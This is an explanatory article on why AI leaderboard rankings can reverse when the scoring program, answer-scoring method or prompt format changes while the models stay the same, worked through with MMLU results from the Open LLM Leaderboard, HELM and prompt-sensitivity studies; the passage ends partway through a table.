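# When AI leaderboard rankings reverse because the evaluation changed and the models did not

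## How a leaderboard score is made and when a ranking can reverse

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a common set of tests. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and continue it. Models have changed places on public leaderboards while their weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how a model responds, stayed the same. The order therefore depends on more than the models themselves, though readers tend to assume that the higher-ranked model is better.

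The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face ran for openly available models, gives two early examples of models being rescored without being retrained. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) showed that Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B on one test under the leaderboard's first scoring program but lost to it under two others. The company then began to rerun the whole table with updated code. In February 2025 it used a new checker for maths answers to rescore all 3,751 models ever submitted, according to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

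The harness is the program that poses the questions, reads the answers and computes the score. A configuration is one full set of harness choices. A rank reversal happens when two unchanged models swap order because the configuration or the scoring rule changed. Following a single question through the harness shows where a reversal can come from.

### From one question to a rank

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. One question that Hugging Face prints asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the correct option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4". The harness first turns the question into a prompt, which might contain the word "Question:", the question, the lettered options, and then "Answer:". It can also put solved examples in front, normally five for MMLU, which makes the prompt a few-shot prompt. The examples show the model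 that a single letter should follow "Answer:".

The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Each step produces only these probabilities, and the harness has two main ways to get an answer from them.

In generation scoring, the software picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the prompt, and repeats this until the text is finished. Code called an answer parser then finds the final answer in the text and compares it with the correct one. In likelihood scoring, the harness looks up the probability the model gives each possible answer and picks the most probable one, ignoring all other tokens. The model doesn't generate any text.

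Likelihood scoring and generation scoring can give the same model different scores on the same question. Hugging Face illustrates this with a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote". Here are some invented probabilities for that case: 30% for "Zygote", 25% for "A", 20% for "B", 15% for "C" and 5% for "D". Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters and awards the point because A, the correct answer, is the most probable of them. Generation scoring awards nothing because the model's output, "Zygote", matches no option. Five solved examples in the prompt would probably make "Zygote" much less probable, and then both methods would award the point.

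In likelihood scoring, the harness may compare whole answer texts instead of letters. It then adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the sum. Some harnesses offset this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, which can change the selected answer. Suppose one option has two tokens at 50% each and another has six tokens at 70% each. The sums are about −1.39 and −2.14, so the short option wins. After dividing by the number of tokens, the scores are about −0.69 and −0.36, so the long option wins.

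Both methods have drawbacks. Likelihood scoring in effect shows the model which answers are possible, and Hugging Face worries that this may help weaker models too much. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell a model over the internet do not always provide. Generation scoring is closer to how people use a chatbot, but the score depends on whether the model puts its answer where the parser is set to read it. Parupudi (2026) points out in *There Is No Neutral Harness* that likelihood scoring is the default in widely used evaluation code, generation is standard for chat models, and papers often fail to state which they used. The choice can change a score enormously. In Parupudi's rerun, gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89% on the same questions, depending on the configuration.

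From here on it is arithmetic. A right answer counts 1, a wrong answer 0, and 600 right answers out of 1,000 make a score of 60%. A leaderboard with several tests then averages them, usually with weights, and sorts the models by the result. The weights decide how much a lead on one test is worth. In September 2026 the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second on version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index. In version 4.3 Artificial Analysis replaced two of the component tests, and both models came out at 53. One of the new tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has a weight of 10%, and Astra leads it by 59.1% to 52.0%. If that percentage enters the average as it stands, the 7.1-point lead is worth about 0.7 of a point on the index. (This is a change of questions and ended in a tie, so it is not a rank reversal in the strict sense.)

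### The condition for a reversal

Most changes to a harness shift most models' scores, but a ranking can reverse only if some scores shift more than others.

Psychological testing has an equation for this. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it to describe a single test question: the score is an intercept, plus a slope times the trait that the test is after, plus noise. If one averages over the questions of a benchmark, and lets the intercept and the slope vary with the model family f and the configuration c, the expected score of model m becomes

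expected score(m, c) = intercept(f, c) + slope(f, c) × ability(m)

A model family is one developer's line of models, such as LLaMA or Falcon, together with its fine-tuned descendants. Ability is a property of the model and does not change with the harness. The slope is the number of points the score rises for each additional unit of ability. The intercept is the number of points a family gains or loses regardless of ability, for instance because its developer trained it to end every answer in a form that the parser recognises.

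Suppose model P from one family leads model Q from another by 63 to 60. If a new configuration lowers every model's score by 10 points, P still leads, by 53 to 50. A shift common to all families, however large, doesn't change the gap between any two models. Now suppose the slopes are equal and the new configuration lowers scores by 12 points in P's family and 7 in Q's. P falls to 51 and Q to 53. The order reverses because the 5-point shift between the families is larger than P's 3-point lead. With a 2-point shift, P would still have led by 1. In general, when slopes are equal, two models swap places if the family-specific shift works against the leader and exceeds the slope times the ability gap.

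Two models in the same family share an intercept and a slope, so their expected scores cannot swap order as long as the slope is positive. If two such models do swap, either the swap is due to chance or the family is too broad a group because the configuration affects its members differently.

When slopes differ, the ranking can depend on the models' ability levels. Suppose models in P's family score 10 + 1.0 × ability and those in Q's family score 30 + 0.6 × ability. P with an ability of 43 scores 53, while Q with an ability of 40 scores 54, so the abler model ranks lower. If both abilities were 30 units higher, P would score 83 and Q would score 72. If a test is so hard, or a parser so strict, that every model scores close to the floor, the slope is near zero, so ability barely affects the score and noise determines the ranking.

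The straight line is a simplification, as Sühr and colleagues say of their own version. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100, so the real line has to bend at both ends. A straight line is good enough for reasoning about models in the middle of the scale.

### Invariance, and questions that favour one family

Psychometricians, who study tests as measuring instruments, have names for the cases above. A test has measurement invariance when people (or models) of equal ability get the same average score whichever group they come from, though the full definition requires the whole distribution of scores to match. Metric invariance is weaker and requires only equal slopes, so a unit of ability adds the same number of points in every family, but one family may have a higher intercept. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and only then is it safe to compare the scores of two families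 directly. The example of 51 against 53 has metric but not scalar invariance.

The same idea applies to single questions. A question has differential item functioning (DIF) when it is easier for one family than for another at equal ability. These differences add up across a test, so if 100 questions out of 1,000 are each 50 percentage points easier for Q's family under some configuration, Q's family gains 5 points on the whole test, which is the shift in the example. DIF in opposite directions on different questions can also cancel out, leaving the total score unchanged. Because ability can't be observed directly, estimating DIF requires a statistical model and a record of the answers to each question.

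Failures of invariance are easy to find when language models are given tests built for people. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave models a 50-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of about a million people. People who agree that they are extraverted tend to disagree that they are introverted, but the models often agreed with both. On a five-point scale, this surplus of agreement averaged close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's value was within the human range, above 89% of respondents. A habit of agreeing is unrelated to extraversion, but it causes an intercept shift by raising the score on every item where agreement counts as the extraverted answer.

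It is an open question whether benchmarks hold up better when the groups are different language models, and Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should assume they do. Their example is MMLU, which has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Fine-tuning on law would raise a model's average without making it more intelligent in any general sense, and developers fine-tune on different data to different degrees. Sühr and colleagues grant that a leaderboard can still be a useful contest. They also report evidence on the other side, including a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks and found that the models kept their order even though their accuracies changed. But that study used new questions with the same scoring, and Sühr and colleagues add that such stability holds only among models trained on the same data.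 Stable rankings are harder to expect among language models from rival developers, because their training data differ and the scoring may change too.

If both configurations had scalar invariance and positive slopes, expected scores in each would depend only on ability and rise with it, so the models would rank in the same order. A genuine reversal between families therefore means that at least one configuration favours a family, but it does not show which one. Such favour can be fair, because keeping to a requested answer format is a real skill. Whether that skill belongs in a score for medical knowledge, for example, depends on what the leaderboard is supposed to measure.

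### How large a gap chance can produce

The discussion so far concerns expected scores, but a leaderboard shows observed scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is then √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on the whole pool. For a score of 60% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points on either side of the score.

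Treating two models' scores as independent makes the standard error of the gap between them √2 times that of a single score, or about 2.2 points. This overstates the error when both models answered the same questions, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends taking the difference question by question instead. The difference is 0 where both models are right or both are wrong, so only the questions that exactly one model gets right contribute to the gap. If those make up 10% of a 1,000-question test, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point.

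So a 3-point lead is 1.4 standard errors on the crude calculation, below the usual threshold of 1.96, and 3 on the paired one, well above it. The 10% disagreement rate is an assumption, though, and may be too low. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model alone. Here that would be about 1.5 points, equivalent to disagreement on some 24% of the questions, and the 3-point lead would fall just short of the threshold.

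Small tests are much noisier. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 questions, and Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points on the crude comparison, or 8 on the paired one, for the gap to be significant. Averaging many answers per question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points, because part of the noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different tries. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and repeats don't remove it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so by Wang's rule of thumb the gap between two models has a standard error of about 6 points on a single run. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the error somewhat, but Astra's 7-point lead there is still weak evidence that it is the better model.

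Even these figures can be too optimistic. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, are not independent, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), estimated that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 1.5 points would then actually be between 2.5 and 3.75.

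A new configuration can act like noise even when a leaderboard rescores the same questions and draws no new sample. Suppose it flips 5% of each model's answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction, independently for the two models and regardless of family. Over 1,000 questions, the gap between the models then typically moves by about 1 point. Two models within one point of each other will often swap under such a change, and the swap is no evidence that the configuration favours either model. This explanation would be implausible for a 5-point swing between families.

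### Comparing whole rankings

When a leaderboard has many models, researchers often summarise the agreement between two rankings with a single number, Kendall's tau. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Three models P, Q and R make three pairs. If one configuration ranks them P, Q, R and another ranks them Q, P, R, then only P and Q have swapped, and tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If the second ranking is R, P, Q, then R has overtaken both of the others, and tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

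Tau falls by the same amount whether two models that swap places are a tenth of a point apart or twenty points apart. It also doesn't depend on where in the ranking the swap happens. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if only the top two swap places, tau is still 0.97, even though the leaderboard has a new winner.

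## MMLU in 2023, scored by three programs

In mid-2023, two MMLU scores circulated for LLaMA-65B, the largest model in Meta's LLaMA family. Hugging Face put its published score at 63.7%, but the code behind the Open LLM Leaderboard gave it 48.8%. The lower score placed it below Falcon-40B, a smaller model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

Users raised the mismatch on the leaderboard's discussion pages. In the thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported in some papers*, one user argued that the absolute scores didn't matter because every model got the same prompt, so the models' order would stay the same. A developer of the leaderboard's scoring program agreed that the difference shouldn't matter, and added that it would be a condemnation of the benchmarks if it did. But when Hugging Face ran eight models through three MMLU programs, some models' scores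 changed far more than others' from one program to another.

### What each program asked and scored

The first program was the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. LLaMA's developers had adapted this code for their paper. The second was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an evaluation suite from Stanford. The third, which the leaderboard used, was the January 2023 version of the LM Evaluation Harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

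All three programs use the same questions and show five solved examples before each one. Their prompts differ by a few words, and their scoring differs much more.

| Program | Prompt | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Opening line names the subject; question and lettered options follow | The correct letter is the most probable of the four |
| HELM | Same opening line; "Question:" before the question | The model writes the correct letter |
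| EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | No opening line; "Question:" and "Choices:" as headings | The correct full answer is the most probable of the four |

An algebra question from the discussion thread asks for the degree of a field extension and offers the answers A. 0, B. 4, C. 2 and D. 6. The correct answer is B. The original code awards the point if the model gives "B" a higher probability than "A", "C" or "D", and HELM awards it if the model writes "B". The EleutherAI harness awarded it if the model gave "4" a higher probability than "0", "2" or "6".

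Sources disagree about which string that last method scores. Hugging Face says it is the letter followed by the text, as in "B. 4". The harness developer in the thread says it is the text alone. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) agrees with the developer, and its account is probably the better one, since Biderman and Schoelkopf work at EleutherAI. The paper calls the method "hybrid" because the prompt lists lettered options but the program scores only their text.

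Two other choices could have changed scores. For MMLU, the leaderboard used the harness's plain accuracy figure, which does not correct for answer length and so favours short answers, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains. The leaderboard also took a simple average of the 57 subject scores, as Hugging Face staff confirmed in thomwolf's *MMLU blog post discussion*, whereas the original code averages over all questions. According to Biderman and colleagues, that averaging choice changes scores by several percentage points.

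### Eight models, 28 pairs

These are Hugging Face's scores in per cent, sorted by the original code. The last column is simple subtraction.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI harness | Change from original to harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 | −9.3 |
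| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 | +9.6 |

The company that runs the leaderboard reran the models to produce this table. The scores in the table's harness column come from the code that produced the leaderboard's first scores.

The original code and HELM give nearly the same scores. They differ by 0.1 of a point for the three larger LLaMA models and by at most 2.4 points, for Falcon-7B. With five examples in the prompt, it made little difference to these models whether a program compared the letters' probabilities or let the model write a letter, although later tests on newer models found much larger gaps between the two methods. The large differences here are between these two programs and the harness, which scored whole answers.

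LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points on the original code and trails it by 3.9 on the harness. Four more of the 28 pairs of models change order somewhere in the table. Each figure below is the first model's score minus the Falcon model's.

| Pair | Original | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B | +7.8 | +6.6 | −3.9 |
| LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B | +2.6 | +1.2 | −7.0 |
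| LLaMA-7B and Falcon-7B | +9.7 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B and Falcon-7B | +1.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B | +0.8 | −2.2 | −1.7 |

All five pairs swap order between the original code and the harness, so Kendall's tau for those two rankings is 0.64. Tau is 0.79 between HELM and the harness, and 0.86 between HELM and the original code.

All five pairs that swapped include a Falcon model. The order stays the same in the six pairs within the LLaMA family, the one pair of Falcon models, and the nine pairs between different non-Falcon families. The swaps are weaker evidence that the harness favoured Falcon than their number suggests, because they are not independent. They come from two models, one of which moved past two others and one past three, and the two moved for different reasons.

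### The floor, and the odd case of Falcon-40B

Random guessing gives 25% on four-option questions. GPT-NeoX-20B, RedPajama-INCITE-7B and Falcon-7B all score within 2 points of that with the original code, and all three gain 7 to 10 points with the harness. The strong models lose points, and the gap between the best and worst model narrows from 38 points with the original code to 19 with the harness.

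The weak models probably know more than their scores under the original code suggest. Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX-20B's output and concluded that the model scores at chance because it fails to follow the letter format. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the same model scored 72.4% when the program compared answer texts with no options listed, and 26.5% when the model had to choose a letter. Scoring the text therefore remains useful for small models. Hugging Face's researchers later used it for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, as they told yixinsong, a user who could not reproduce their figure, in *MMLU doesn't match on lm-evaluation-harness*.

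A strong model may be able to pick the right letter but still get the question wrong under the text method. To be scored correct, the text of the right answer must have the highest total probability, which also depends on how long and how unusual the wording is.

Biderman and colleagues better isolated the effect of scoring by keeping the MMLU prompt the same and changing only what the program scored. Their prompt included no solved examples, and they used a later version of the harness.

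| Model | Letters scored | Answer text scored | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.1 | 59.7 | −7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.6 | 48.3 | −10.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3 | 39.8 | −1.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 29.1 | +3.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 24.5 | 27.6 | +3.1 |

The range of scores narrows here too, and Falcon-7B gains about as much as GPT-NeoX-20B, which comes from a different developer. Yet the five models stay in the same order. Biderman and colleagues rightly warn that the choice of prompt can change rankings, but in their own MMLU figures the scores shifted a lot without changing the ranking.

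A ranking cannot reverse if every model's score shrinks along the same curve. On the original code, Falcon-40B scored between LLaMA-30B and LLaMA-13B. Any order-preserving conversion from original scores to harness scores would have kept it between their harness scores of 45.7% and 37.7%, and linear interpolation gives about 44%. Falcon-40B scored 52.7% on the harness, almost 9 points above that estimate and higher than every LLaMA model. It lost 3 points, while LLaMA-30B lost 13 and LLaMA-13B lost 9, so something other than the floor separated Falcon-40B from LLaMA.

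Falcon-7B's rise does not need such an explanation, because most of it was shared by the two other models that had scored near 25%. Falcon-7B gained 2.5 points more than they did.

### Which reversals are larger than the noise

Biderman and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 0.8 points on either side of their MMLU scores. If we treat the models as independent, the interval for the gap between two of them is about 1.1 points on either side. For a reversal to be convincing, each model's lead should be larger than that.

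Between the original code and the harness, the two reversals with Falcon-40B pass, but the three with Falcon-7B don't. Falcon-7B leads LLaMA-7B by only 0.8 of a point on the harness, so that pair went from a clear LLaMA lead to a tie. It leads RedPajama-INCITE-7B by 1.0 on the harness and trails GPT-NeoX-20B by 0.8 on the original code. The gap between Falcon-7B and LLaMA-7B changed by more than 10 points, too much to be chance, but the floor accounts for most of that change.

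The intervals may be too narrow, because a simple average over subjects gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, which adds noise. Also, at the most pessimistic end of Messing's estimate, true standard errors are 2.5 times the reported ones, which would raise the 1.1 points to about 2.8. LLaMA-30B's 2.6-point lead on the original code would then be within the noise, and only the reversal between LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B would remain.

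That leaves only one informative Falcon model, which is too few for a claim about the family. Any two scores fit a straight line, so the two Falcon scores can't show whether the family follows its own. The lower score is also at the floor, where the original code barely measures ability. Falcon-40B might have kept its score because of something common to Falcon models or something specific to that model. Models from the same developer can differ in this way. In the rerun by Biderman and colleagues, Mistral AI's weaker model, Mistral-7B, lost 3 points more than its stronger one, Mixtral-8x7B, against the general trend.

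Biderman and colleagues note that the developers of Falcon and GPT-NeoX reported results in the hybrid set-up when they released the models. This could explain a family effect, because a team that tracks scores in one set-up during development may end up with a model that suits it. Nobody has shown that this happened with Falcon.

### Did the harness mishandle LLaMA's tokens?

In the thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, leaderboard users proposed a simpler cause, a tokenisation error in the harness that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. One estimated that a newer version of the code would raise LLaMA-based models' scores by about 5 points on average and take LLaMA-65B to 63.7% on MMLU. Another concluded that Falcon-40B led because of the scoring problem and not because it was a better model.

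To score an answer, a harness must distinguish the answer's tokens from the prompt's. It can tokenise the two separately and join the results, but Biderman and colleagues point out that most tokenisers do not guarantee the same tokens as when they process the whole text at once. The difference usually comes from spaces. In *Tokenization*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user split a text into pieces and got an extra space token at the start of one piece that was absent when the text was tokenised whole.

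Suppose such a token opens all four answers. Its probability is the same each time, so it cancels when the harness compares the sums. But the model must then predict the rest of each answer after a stray space, a sequence that was rare in its training data, so its probabilities become a less accurate measure of its knowledge. This bug would cause an intercept shift by lowering scores only for model families whose tokenisers behave this way.

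The MMLU scores returned to normal after the fix, but the users credited two code changes, and only one of them dealt with tokenisation. The other made the harness score the answer letters, as the original code does. The programmer who described this second change in the earlier thread reported 46.9% for LLaMA-13B, up from 37.7% on the old harness and matching the LLaMA paper. He reported 32.2% for LLaMA-7B, against 35.1% in the paper. If the tokenisation was still uncorrected when he ran the test, the switch to letters alone closed the gap for LLaMA-13B.

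Strong models could have done badly on the old harness even without the bug. The rerun by Biderman and colleagues used version 0.4.2, which moves trailing spaces into the answer to avoid this kind of error, and scoring the text still lowered Mistral-7B's score by 10 points. The bug might explain why LLaMA lost so many more points than Falcon-40B.

Better evidence for that comes from ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions on which the leaderboard also compared answer texts. In July 2023 the developer wonhosong reported in *Score gap in arc challenge* that a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA-based model scored 65.2% locally but 58.3% on the leaderboard. Hugging Face replied that LLaMA models treat white space differently and that the earlier harness had "handicapped" them. When Hugging Face reran the test, the model scored 64.9%. *Platypus-30B score discrepancies* reports a similar gap for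 another LLaMA-based model, which scored 64.6% in its developers' run and 57.6% on the leaderboard. Its leaderboard scores on the other three tests were within 1 to 3% of the developers' results.

Adding the correction of about 6.6 points to the LLaMA scores on the old harness would put LLaMA-65B at 55.4%, ahead of Falcon-40B's 52.7%, and LLaMA-30B at 52.3%, about level with Falcon-40B. This estimate is rough because it applies a correction from one test to another, and the leaderboard corrected for answer length on ARC but not on MMLU. Still, it makes the bug a plausible cause of the main reversal. Settling the question would require rerunning the old MMLU scoring on both LLaMA and Falcon models with only the tokenisation corrected.

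### The public leaderboard after the fix

Hugging Face kept the EleutherAI harness, which by then matched the original code, and reran the leaderboard. It had considered using whichever program gave the highest average score, to show as much of the models' capability as possible, and said this would favour the original code. In its own table, however, HELM's average is slightly higher than the original code's (42.6% against 42.3%), and the old harness averages 40.2%. The program chosen this way would also depend on which models are in the sample, since the old harness gives the weakest three their best scores.

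The July problem led Hugging Face to take many LLaMA-based models off the board and rerun them, just as Meta released Llama 2. Users in *Where did all of the Llama-1-65b fine tunings go???* accused the company of favouring Meta. Hugging Face replied that it had arranged Llama 2's evaluation with Meta in advance and that the timing was a coincidence. The thread also revealed a fault unrelated to the harness. Two WizardLM entries averaged 31.6, more than 20 points below copies of the same models uploaded by others, probably because the submission form listed their files as complete weights when they held only the differences from LLaMA's weights.

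Even after the harness was repaired, widely used evaluation programs still differ on how to treat the space between "Answer:" and the letter that follows. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two conventions. The program either treats the space as part of the prompt and looks up the token "B", or treats it as part of the answer and looks up " B" as a single token. All 15 models in the study scored 0.1 to 2.5 points higher on MMLU under the second convention, and Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in first place.

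*Mind the Gap* emphasizes that change at the top, but the leads were 0.4 and 0.6 of a point, both within the noise by the crude calculation. Only one other pair of the 105 swapped order, Gemma 3 4B and its instruction-tuned version. The joined token raised the scores of the three Qwen models by 1.3 to 1.8 points and those of the three Mistral models by 0.1 to 0.4. This hints at a difference between families, though the gains for the five Llama models range from 0.3 to 2.5. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, the joined token raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score by more than 11 points.

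### HELM's standard run in 2024

Developers kept publishing MMLU scores from their own configurations. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang give the example of Google's Gemini Ultra announcement. Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0%, from a method in which the model reasons before answering, with the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 using the ordinary five-example method. With five examples and no such reasoning method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. It therefore led GPT-4 by 3.6 points in Google's comparison but would have trailed by 2.7 points if Google had used the five-example score for both models.

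In 2024, Mai and Liang tried to replace such figures with one standard run. They used the full test in all 57 subjects, gave every model the same five examples per subject, and scored the letter each model wrote. They gave up comparing probabilities because several companies, including Anthropic, did not supply them.

Mai and Liang still made exceptions to the standard prompt for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's interface rejected any prompt for Claude 2 that was not laid out as a conversation, so they had to rewrite the prompts. Claude 3 accepted the standard prompt but replied in full sentences, so they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Without the instruction, Claude 3 would have lost points for the way it answered, but adding it gave Claude 3 help that other models did not get.

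Most of HELM's results were close to the developers' own, but all eight models available only through an interface scored lower on HELM, by 1.4 to 5.0 points and 3.1 on average. Claude 2.1 had the largest drop, from 78.5% to 73.5%, and GPT-4 scored 4.0 points lower. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher on average, and only one of them, Mistral 7B, scored more than 0.2 points lower, with a drop of 3.5.

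Fifteen of the 300 pairs among the 25 models change order between the developers' figures and HELM's. In 12 of those 15 pairs, a downloadable model overtakes one available only through an interface. For example, Claude 2.1 led Qwen1.5 72B by 1.0 points on the developers' figures and trailed it by 3.9 points on HELM.

This pattern may have arisen because companies that sell access to their models chose prompts that produced higher scores for their own reports, or because HELM's bare format suits chat-trained commercial models less well. The comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because the developers' scores come from many configurations, some of them undisclosed.

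## Changing only the wording and layout of the prompt

The developers and HELM measured MMLU scores with evaluation setups that differed in several ways. Researchers have also run narrower tests that change only the prompt around the question and keep the same questions and scoring method. These tests are reruns and simulations, not events on public leaderboards.

### One question, two layouts

Here is an invented question in a common layout:

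```
Question: Which planet is nearest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

And here is the same question in another:

```
QUESTION - Which planet is nearest to the Sun? || A) Venus || B) Mercury || C) Mars || D) Earth || ANSWER -
```

The second version uses capitals, dashes instead of colons, and bars instead of line breaks, but a person would answer both versions the same way. A harness can also reword the instruction before the question, use different solved examples, or change the separator between examples.

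Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply starts. This arrangement of markers, called a chat template, differs between model families. A harness can wrap the question in the template or send the bare text. It can also put all the solved examples into one user message or present them as earlier exchanges. Without the template, the prompt doesn't look like the conversations a chat model was trained on, which could lower some families' scores more than others'. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the template for every model and put the examples and the question in one user message, so their experiments don't show how leaving out the template would affect a ranking.

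### Random formats and reworded instructions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar of prompt formats. It varies the capitalization of field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separator after each name, the mark between fields and the style of any option labels. The field names stay the same, so the meaning does too. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models, keeping the solved examples and their order the same. They mostly used likelihood scoring.

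The median spread between the best and worst formats' accuracy was 7.5 points. Chance alone would produce a smaller spread. If each of the ten formats had its own sample of 1,000 questions, a model near 50% accuracy would show a spread of about 5 points by chance, and using the same questions for every format, as was done here, reduces that further.

Some spreads were far larger. In a task that asks the model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The lower score is well below chance, and likelihood scoring uses no answer parser that could have missed correct answers, so the prompt with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

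Sclar and colleagues also counted how often a model that led another by at least 2 points under one format trailed it by at least 2 under another. This happened 14.1% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second. Two careful researchers using different formats could therefore publish opposite results that are both statistically significant.

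The two rates are nearly equal, although one pair of models comes from a single family and the other from two. If a format affected all models in a family similarly, the two LLaMA-2 models would rarely swap ranks. Formats seem to affect models individually, so a reversal between LLaMA and Falcon isn't by itself evidence of a family effect.

Su and colleagues changed only the character between the solved examples in the prompt, and tried 30 different ones. MMLU scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B, and each of the three came first under some character. GPT-4o ranged from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its mean was 69.3% and its standard deviation 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A harness designer would be unlikely to choose the question mark, and the ordinary line break was among the best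 separators. So the experiment is stronger evidence that someone could manipulate a ranking than that existing rankings are wrong by this much.

Rewording the instruction can have similar effects. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase task instructions and then removed the faulty paraphrases by hand. This left about 240 per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language puzzles, and 175 per task for the harder BIG-bench Hard. They compared the rankings of up to 16 open models under these wordings using Kendall's W, which measures agreement among many rankings, as tau does for two. W is 1 if every wording gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks.

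In the most striking case, T0pp ranked first of 11 models on a BIG-bench Hard task under one wording and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues chose this pair of wordings because its rankings agreed least among the roughly 15,000 pairs that 175 wordings make. They also tested each model on only 100 questions per wording, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and models with similar scores would often swap places by chance alone.

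Some of the smaller edits, though, changed scores by more than chance can explain. One LMENTRY instruction asks for a word that "excludes" a given letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" raised Flan-T5-XL's score from 19% to 81% but lowered the score of Flan-T5-large, another size of the same model, from 54% to 12%.

The rankings of more recent models still change when the prompt does. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change to the prompt, such as typos or extra quotation marks and line breaks, altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. A swap in any of the 15 pairs counts, even between two nearly tied models, so the figure is weak evidence that the reversals were large.

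### Giving each model its best prompt

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) reran seven HELM benchmarks with six models and five prompting methods. The baseline was HELM's prompt without solved examples. "New layout" put the same instruction into the format of DSPy, a framework for building prompts, and "step by step" also asked the model to reason before answering. The other two methods also asked for reasoning, and searched training questions for solved examples that raised the score. One of these two also searched for better instructions.

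The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | HELM's prompt | New layout | Step by step | Best of the five | Gain over HELM's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.2 | +2.3 |
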